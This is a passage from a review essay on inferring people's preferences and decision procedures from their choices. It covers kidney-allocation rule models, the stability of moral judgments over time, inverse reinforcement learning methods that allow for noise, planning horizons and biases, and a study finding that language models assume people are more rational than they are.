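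The simulated decision-makers provide a clearer test, because the researchers know which rules they followed. One gave patients a point each for having any dependents, waiting more than six years and having more years to gain than the other patient, with some random noise. The model recovered both thresholds, which logistic regression cannot represent. It also predicted better than logistic regression and a neural network for four of the five simulated decision-makers. The exception, as one would expect from the axioms, was the one who simply counted the features in each patient's favour.

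### Whose rules are they?

When two models predict equally well, the one that is easier to read is more useful to someone who wants to check it. But being readable doesn't make it a better description of how people decide. Logistic regression, which assumes linear effects and fixed weights, is also easy to read and fits the real participants almost as well.

The combining rule is an even weaker basis for claims about procedure, because the researchers fixed it in advance. Their program adds up the edited scores for everybody, so it can't detect that one person adds while another works down a list. One of the simulated decision-makers worked down a list. It first looked for a patient with dependents, then compared years of life gained if both patients had dependents, and then waiting times. The model still predicted its choices well, just as a weighted sum reproduced the answers that Clara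 reached with a checklist.

The model therefore mainly learns how much each value of each feature is worth to each person. This is still useful, because a machine with the wrong curve could choose the wrong patient when families are larger. For a patient with six dependents, a linear rule that gives 3 points per dependent gives 18 points, while the threshold rule gives 5. But this could be a better account of people's preferences under a single shared procedure. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the model replaces the fixed weights with flexible curves but still adds up the results.

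Showing that these rules are the ones people actually use would require evidence other than the choices used to fit them. Researchers could ask people to describe their rules before showing them the fitted ones, or record which features people look at and in what order. Cousins and colleagues say their models still need user studies.

### Rules that change within a week

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested whether people stick to the same answers and rules. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. In each session, people made 60 choices between patients described by eight features. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes swapping sides of the screen.

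On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They changed their answers more often when they valued the two patients similarly, when their choices seemed to depend on many features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the changes are more than random noise.

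However, random noise would produce part of this pattern. Under the softmax rule or a sequential sampling model, someone whose preferences and procedure never change will still switch answers more often when two patients are close in value. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients might pick either one while following a stable strategy.

The researchers also fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Because each model was fitted to only 60 choices, two models of the same person would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed. But this error shouldn't depend on the time between sessions, and the models' agreement fell slightly as that time grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some people therefore probably did change, though time explains little of the disagreement.

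To see how people changed, the researchers split them at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models:

- 147 people were stable on both measures, and 49 had stable answers but changing models. Both groups came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them.
- 55 people had unstable answers but stable models. They kept using many features in much the same way.
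- 153 people were unstable on both measures, and the weights in their models shifted a good deal between sessions.

For the last group, the researchers report a strong correlation (0.74) between the session number and how far the weights had moved. But their measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it cannot fall. Better evidence of a problem comes from neural networks fitted to each person, which made errors 16 percentage points more often for this group than for people who were stable on both measures. In three of four tests, these errors also became more common as the number of choices between the training data and the prediction grew.

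People who began by weighing several features and ended up relying mostly on one may have changed their decision procedure in little more than a week. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought, and their choices don't show which. A machine should probably ignore a shortcut somebody took because she was tired, but follow a view she reached by thinking about the question.

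Asking people how they decide may not reveal their decision rules either. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and these ratings matched the fitted models least well for people with stable answers. These people's choices seemed to depend on few features, but they reported that more had mattered. Either they had noticed features that rarely changed their decisions, or they were describing how they thought they ought to decide.

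### What pooling the sessions can hide

These changes weaken the claim that a fitted rule belongs to a person. Suppose a woman gives patients 2 points per dependent in the first week, and 2 points for having any dependents at all in the second. Her scores for zero, one and two dependents are 0, 2 and 4 in the first week and 0, 2 and 2 in the second. A model fitted to both weeks will give scores of about 0, 2 and 3, and a researcher will conclude that each extra dependent matters less to her than the last, although she never held that view. The participant whose rules Cousins and colleagues describe in detail had a curve with a similar shape. That participant may have changed rules in this way, but a stable view is equally possible.

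Their accuracy test wouldn't reveal such a change. They split each person's answers at random, so the training and test sets both contained choices from throughout the experiment. Fitting the model to the first week and predicting the second would be a harder test of whether people's rules last.

Boerstler and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a fitted model reflects the particular person. In their experiment with five features, models fitted to different sessions with the same person made the same prediction about 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73% of the time. For comparison, the researchers simulated a person who followed a strict list of rules without error, and models fitted to different sessions of that simulation agreed 89% of the time.

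On these figures, people agree with themselves across sessions only slightly more than they agree with strangers. The comparison probably understates how distinctive people are, because each model of a whole person used data from all of their sessions, while each model of a single session used much less data. The gap between 80% and 89% also doesn't establish that people changed their procedure. The simulated rule-follower made no mistakes, so a person who kept to one procedure but sometimes made mistakes would also score below 89%.

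### Should a machine reason as its user does?

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should be able to build systems that match people's reasoning as well as their choices, though they don't claim that such systems are always best. One reason they give is that some people won't let a machine decide for them in serious matters unless it reasons roughly as they would and can explain that reasoning truthfully. People may also find familiar reasoning easier to check, and in moral matters they may want a decision made for reasons they accept.

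They support this with a survey of 150 Americans, who compared three imaginary, equally accurate AI systems. One couldn't explain its decisions, one explained reasoning that might feel foreign, and one explained reasoning designed to mirror that of "a thoughtful, informed person". A clear majority preferred the human-like system in five of 16 areas, including moral advice, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to care about the difference in weather forecasting and meeting scheduling.

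This is fair evidence that people want human-like reasoning for some decisions, but weaker evidence that they want a copy of their own. A thoughtful, informed person may decide differently from the respondent, and describing the alternative as foreign probably made people less likely to choose it. A separate question asked more directly about AI that decides as the respondent would "with sufficient time and information". For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter called this essential and about another quarter called it very desirable. But even this describes how people would like to decide, which may differ from how they actually decide. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says she values varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change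 the model or the decision.

Critics of learning each person's decision rules say that a machine should earn trust by its results, and that matching people's judgments is enough. They argue that if two systems would always give the kidney to the same patient, that patient has no reason to care which one reasons like the doctor. They also worry that imitating a person's reasoning would reduce accuracy and require too much data from each person. The edit-then-add model predicted kidney decisions at least as well as its rivals, which partly addresses the worry about accuracy. But logistic regression did nearly as well without any editing rules, which supports the critics. On data, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues reply that developers could start with narrow tasks and ask people for their reasons, which should reduce the number of choices they need to collect. How much asking helps depends on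 how accurately people can report their reasons.

The people in the kidney interviews were divided about AI systems. One worried about them because "They don't think like me." Three others hoped a machine would be more objective than they were, because they suspected they were biased, for instance towards patients with children because they were parents too. A machine that learned to reason as they did would also learn any such bias.

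## Inverse reinforcement learning with shared and individual procedures

The kidney model learns separate editing rules for each person but adds up the scores in the same way for everyone. Designers of IRL methods must similarly choose what may differ between people and what stays the same. The table orders the options from strictest to loosest.

| What may differ between people | What the learner assumes about everyone | What it can mistake for a preference |
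|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The same steps, settings and amount of noise | Carelessness, short-sightedness, rules of thumb |
| Rewards and noise | The same steps and settings | Short-sightedness, rules of thumb |
| Rewards, noise and one setting, such as how far ahead people plan | The same steps | Rules of thumb |
| The whole procedure | Only that it is on some list, or close to rational | Any procedure the assumption leaves out |

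Models that let the decision procedure vary between people need more data, so researchers who use them usually restrict another part of the model. Several of the methods below can handle short-sighted or unskilled people only because they assume that these people all want the same thing.

### Different rewards, same procedure

Earlier attempts to sort players of repeated public-good games into types left 16% to 32% of behaviour classified as "confused" or "other". Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain this behaviour using 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people.

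They first grouped players by the shape of their contributions over time, so two people who stopped cooperating in different rounds could still count as alike. They then assumed that every player is a Q-learner, someone who keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation, adjusts it after every round, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In their model, a player has two reward functions, one cooperative and one selfish, and may switch between them from one round to the next. Adding the second reward function improved predictions on held-out data more than any further addition did.

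In the model, steady free-riders and steady cooperators stick to one intention. Another group of 628 "Switchers", 21% of the total, have a nearly even chance of changing intention each round. Hausladen and colleagues argue that this switching is neither noise nor gradual learning. But someone who tossed a coin each round to decide whether to give a lot or a little would behave in much the same way, and a model with two intentions can represent that person as someone whose goals keep changing.

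Switchers made up 41% of players in 7-round games, 34% in 10-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people in short games haven't yet settled on a strategy and are trying out both. If so, the switching comes from how these people decide, and their preferences may not have changed.

The researchers advise patience with Switchers, because their defections often reverse. The same advice would suit players who choose by tossing a coin, but patience is unlikely to persuade either group to cooperate. Switchers' contributions followed other players' only weakly (correlation 0.14, compared with 0.41 for the other types).

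### Allowing for noise

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studies how people work out what somebody else wants. Participants played dictator games with two options, sometimes making the choice and sometimes predicting another player's. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which helps separate motives that are hard to tell apart when a dictator divides a fixed sum. If she divides 10 points, every point she gives, up to an even split, both helps the other player and narrows the gap between them, so her gift doesn't show which of these she cares about.

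The researchers model the observer as a Bayesian who starts with a range of beliefs about the chooser's utility function and updates them after each choice. Suppose a dictator can take 4 points and leave the other player 1, or take 3 and leave 5. The observer thinks the dictator is equally likely to be selfish or to give the other player's points half the weight of her own. Taking 4 points is worth one point more than taking 3 to a selfish dictator, and one point less to a generous one. With a λ of 1 in the softmax rule, a selfish dictator takes 4 points 73% of the time and a generous one 27%. After seeing three such choices, the observer should be 95% sure that the dictator is selfish. With a λ of 0.25, the observer would need to see twelve to be as sure.

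How quickly an observer learns therefore depends on how noisy they think the other person is. The model estimates this perceived noise separately for each participant, but the estimate also reflects how erratic the participant's own predictions are, because the series of games were too short to estimate the two separately.

This model matched participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian models and over 15,000 models in which people sort others into types. When the researchers fitted utility functions to the choosers, most gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight but gave their own about nine times as much. They also minded being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed and what the participants expected of each other.

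The results are good evidence that people think of others' motives as matters of degree. They are weaker evidence on whether choosers share a decision procedure, because the model applies the softmax rule to every chooser's utilities. In one of the experiments, participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences Stanley and colleagues had set in advance, so there were no differences between human choosers' procedures to find.

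People can also differ in skill. Some IRL methods estimate a separate noise parameter for each demonstrator (the person or program whose behaviour the learner observes). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no noise model and instead specifies how far each demonstrator's behaviour may fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit, so each new demonstrator can rule out more candidates.

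They tested this on a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which were useful shortcuts. Each of 20 demonstrators knew about one portal and ignored the others, so most of them walked past any given portal. A standard learner tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, so it has little basis for giving a high reward to using a portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best route fell short under the inferred rewards. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.39 to 0.04 with their method but only from 0.56 to 0.55 with the standard one.

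In a second test, they trained a small language model on answers from five demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. Their method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method, which is worse than guessing.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues assume nothing about the steps people take to reach a decision, so a demonstrator could weigh everything up or follow a checklist. But someone has to supply the limits, and everyone has to want the same thing. If Anna and Marc want different things, a reward function that satisfies both of their limits may be a compromise that describes neither of them.

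### Allowing one setting to vary

People who want the same things can still choose differently because some look further ahead. Suppose two people can each have either 1 point after one step or 10 points after ten steps. The first person has a discount factor γ of 0.9, so the distant prize is worth 10 · 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 to them now and the near one 0.9, and they wait. The second has a γ of 0.7, which makes the values 0.28 and 0.7, so they take the near prize. A learner that assumes a γ of 0.9 for both will infer that the distant prize gives the second person less than 2.6 points, rather than 10.

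In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) estimated one reward function for everybody and a separate discount factor, γ, for each person. They tested two algorithms on simulated experts in three small worlds. With three experts who made softmax choices, only the true discount factors were compatible with any reward function. With two experts in the simplest world, every pair of discount factors had some reward function that fitted the experts' behaviour perfectly, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. The algorithm for experts who never make mistakes recovered the order of the discount factors but not their exact values.

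Variety therefore helps this learner, because each additional expert adds more constraints than unknowns. But this works only because the experts share a reward function. If each had their own, another expert would bring another set of unknown rewards. Yao and colleagues leave the case where reward functions also vary for future work.

They also treat γ as a planning horizon, though it could equally be a preference. The person who takes the near prize may have failed to think ten steps ahead, or she may care less about later rewards, and her γ is the same in both cases. A helpful machine should point out the distant prize to her in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

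Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the horizon change from moment to moment and tested the idea on people. In one computer task, 52 people crossed a road with traffic, and in another, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The learner infers one reward function and trains several policies on it, each of which explicitly adds up rewards over a different number of steps h. It then combines them:

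P(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) · π_h(a | s)

Here π_h(a | s) is the probability that a planner with depth h takes action a in situation s, and p(h | s) is the weight on that depth in situation s. A person might look ten steps ahead on an empty road and two steps ahead when a car is close.

The researchers trained the models on some traffic scenarios and tested how often they predicted people's actions in others.

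| Method | Crossing a road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with an unlimited horizon | 55% | 63% |
| One planning depth throughout | 61% | 65% |
| Depth fixed within each attempt | 62% | 68% |
| Depth depends on the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 69% | 79% |

Letting depth depend on the situation improved on the standard method by about nine or ten points. On the road-crossing task, a single depth gave more than half of that gain. Plain imitation predicted best. A rule of thumb based on the time left before a collision matched imitation on the highway (79%) but did much worse on the crossing (49%). The highway result may only mean that drivers left the controls alone most of the time, since the task recorded an action five times a second.

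For learning what people want, the inferred rewards matter more than these accuracies. The rewards from the new method and the standard one correlated at 0.75 on the crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 on the crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway, so changing the assumption about planning altered the rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same method. In these tasks, the standard method's unrealistic horizon seems to have harmed its predictions more than its estimates of what people wanted. However, nobody knows these people's true rewards, so both methods could be wrong in the same way.

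Kim, Jeong and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with people's questionnaire answers. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their planning depth more when a car was close (a correlation of 0.42 after accounting for their scores in the task). But this change in depth was hard to reproduce across training runs, so it isn't yet a reliable measure of how a person plans.

### Two systems, and people who are still learning

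People who share a procedure can also differ in self-control. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) assumes that everybody has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and that the reflective system incurs a penalty for overruling the impulsive one. Suppose the impulsive system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the reflective system values them at −1 and 1. If the penalty for overruling the impulse is ψ, the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ overall and the donut −1, so the person picks the smoothie when ψ is below 2.

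If she orders today for tomorrow, both systems discount the snack, the impulsive one more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.9 for the other, the smoothie is worth 0.9 − 0.6ψ and the donut −0.9. She therefore orders the smoothie when ψ is below 3. Someone with a ψ of 2.5 will eat a donut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

A learner that assumes a single stable reward function cannot consistently explain these two choices. If it mostly observes her eating donuts, it will infer that she wants them and may put some within reach. Peysakhovich shows that standard IRL can recommend changes that leave such a person worse off, and adapts an IRL algorithm to infer both systems' rewards. Someone using the adapted version must still decide that the reflective system's goals are the ones that count. That may be right for a dieter who pays a trainer to get her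 out of bed, but it is less obviously right for a dictator-game player whose first impulse is to share.

People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who samples several film genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. The paper proves what an observer could learn from her under two assumptions, but doesn't test either on people.

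Under the weaker assumption, her average shortfall compared with always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which genre she likes best, but perhaps nothing about the others. If she has always watched thrillers, she may love them and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally.

The stronger assumption is that her choices settle into a softmax pattern based on her true preferences. An observer can then work out how she ranks the genres, and how strongly she prefers one to another, from how often she picks each. If she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and dramas 10%, and λ is 1, a thriller is worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than a comedy, and a comedy is worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than a drama.

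The observer learns more in the second case because the viewer keeps making mistakes and the mistakes follow a known rule. If the viewer watches comedies 30% of the time because her sister picks the film on those evenings, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax assumption doesn't represent the limits on people's reasoning well.

### Learning the procedure from behaviour

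In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make a neural network learn the whole decision procedure instead of one or two of its settings. The network takes in a map and a reward function and produces behaviour. They trained it until it behaved like the demonstrator, then searched for the rewards that would make it produce the demonstrator's behaviour on maps where the rewards were unknown.

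Behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from procedure, so they made further assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on all sufficiently similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people may have special habits for particular tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the demonstrator's rewards on some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrator.

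The experiment used 12 simulated demonstrators in random mazes. Six were consistent. Of these, one planned perfectly, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were prone to temptation in different ways. The other six were noisy versions of the same planners. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a machine would earn by acting on what it had inferred.

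| Learner | Average over 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Network that assumes softmax choices | 80% |
| Network that learns the procedure, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Network that learns the procedure, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Network that learns the procedure without that start | 3% |

Learning the procedure helped, but the networks planned only approximately, which considerably reduced the reward they earned. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, a learner with an exact planner earned 98%, while the networks that learned the procedure earned less than 90%. The exact planner made no allowance for bias, yet it also earned between 96% and 99% with four of the five consistent but biased demonstrators. A biased demonstrator usually reached the best square eventually, which was often enough to reveal where it was. The exact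 planner earned only 9% when the demonstrator was unbiased but noisy, so in these mazes a wrong assumption about noise was far more harmful than one about bias.

The researchers also tested how well the networks predicted each demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. For the perfect planner, the network without the helpful start was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the network with it. The more accurate network, shown in the last row, had learned almost nothing useful about the planner's rewards, so judging a learner by its predictions can be misleading.

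Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations for each kind of demonstrator, and in the experiments with some known rewards, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of those demonstrations. No person will supply that much data about dividing money. A learner could pool data from many people, but it would have to assume that they share the procedure it is trying to learn. Shah and colleagues concluded that practical systems would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what people already know about human biases. Much of the later work has sought that middle ground by adding one human limitation at a time, such as a short horizon or limited attention.

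### A mixture of procedures

Another option is to write down several complete procedures and let the data show how common each one is. For a person i with choices D_i, the model is

P(D_i) = Σ_k π_k ∫ P(D_i | k, θ) · g_k(θ) dθ

Here k is a procedure, such as weighing payoffs or following a checklist, and π_k is the share of people who use it. The distribution g_k describes the preferences θ among those people. P(D_i | k, θ) is the probability that someone who uses procedure k and has preferences θ would make the choices D_i.

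Each procedure needs its own distribution g_k because people who decide differently may also want different things on average. If responders who never look at the other player's payoff care less about it than the rest do, a single distribution for everybody would overstate their generosity.

Suppose 20% of responders are like Marc and refuse anything below half. The other 80% weigh payoffs, and their values of α follow the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. One responder refuses 400 points out of 1,000. Among those who weigh payoffs, only the 10% with an α of 4 would do that, and they are 8% of all responders. The probability that this responder is like Marc is therefore 20/28, or 71%.

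More refusals of low offers won't change this figure, because both kinds of responder refuse 300 and 200. An offer of 470 would distinguish the two kinds, since someone with an α of 4 accepts it and Marc doesn't. The learner's conclusion about Marc's procedure also depends on what it assumed about other people's preferences. If it had assumed that half of those who weigh payoffs have an α of 4, the probability after the refusal of 400 would have been only 33%. If it had put no upper limit on α, even a refusal of 470 would leave both explanations possible.

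Noise in people's choices makes it even harder to tell which procedure a person uses. Suppose one procedure predicts that a person accepts certain offers 70% of the time and another predicts 60%. If the first is correct, a learner that starts with even odds needs about 140 answers, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. The Swiss responders gave 24 answers each. Data from many people can show how common each procedure is, but identifying one person's procedure takes many of her choices or a few well-chosen offers.

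A record of what people look at can separate some procedures much more quickly. In the experiment by Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson, dictators with ten seconds to decide saw both players' payoffs on 94% of choices. If everyone who weighs payoffs looks that often, a single choice made without opening the other player's box favours "never looks" over "weighs" by about 17 to 1. Two such choices favour it by nearly 280 to 1 if each failure to look is independent, but a careless person may skip the box several times in a row. The record also can't separate Anna from Marc, because each needs to see both payoffs.

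### What response times would add

Response times are easier to collect than eye movements, and a learner that assumes the sequential sampling model could use them to estimate how strong a preference is. In this model, the drift v is the strength of the preference and the threshold b is the person's caution. The probability P of choosing the preferred option determines b · v, and dividing 2P − 1 by the average decision time T gives v/b. Suppose somebody chooses her preferred option 67% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time on average. Her b · v is then about 0.35 and her v/b about 0.70, which gives a drift of about 0.5 and a threshold of about 0.7. These estimates indicate that her preference is weak and that she decides in a hurry.

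All of this assumes that everybody gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. But Clara follows a checklist, and she accepts a fair offer after one question and an unfair but kind one after two. Suppose each question takes her a second. She always accepts both offers, so P is 1 and v/b is 1/T, and the learner infers that she likes the fair offer twice as much as the unfair one. If it then has to choose for her between 200 points for each player and a kind offer that gives her 450 points and the other player 550, it will pick the 200 each. Her choices alone would have left the ranking open, but the learner treats the order of her questions as a measure of how strongly she prefers each offer.

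The learner also has to subtract the time people spend on things other than deciding, such as reading the numbers. If it subtracts the same amount for everyone, a slow reader's preferences will look weaker than they are.

### What language models assume about people

A language model that advises people, or infers what they want from their actions, also needs some account of how people decide. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models from 2024 on 9,831 choices people had made between gambles. A typical choice would be between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. They asked the models to predict what a participant would choose, then compared the predictions with the option that had the higher expected value (the average payout).

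When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with it at 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at only 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions followed expected value much less closely, but most models also predicted people's choices less well. GPT-4-Turbo's answers suggested that it sometimes did not use the probabilities.

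Human error doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.94 and 0.48. Someone who takes $5 for certain over an even chance of $12 gives up a dollar on average, but that may reflect a preference for avoiding risk. The human figures are also shares of participants, ranging from 0% to 100%, so they could hardly match a yes-or-no benchmark perfectly. The models were still wrong about what people would do. In a trial of 1,000 choices, the models that reasoned step by step also gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated a question, so their answers didn't reflect that some people would choose differently. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

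In the second part of the study, the language models read about a person who had chosen one set of objects over others and inferred how much that person liked each object. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes rational choice and at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. People seem to expect others to be more rational than they are themselves.

Newer language models may predict people's choices about gambles better, and training on records of real choices should help. But people asked whether a model has understood someone may not notice a wrong assumption about how that person decides, because they are likely to make the same assumption. Many readers who learn that Marc turned down 490 points would infer, as the softmax learner does, that he really hates being behind.
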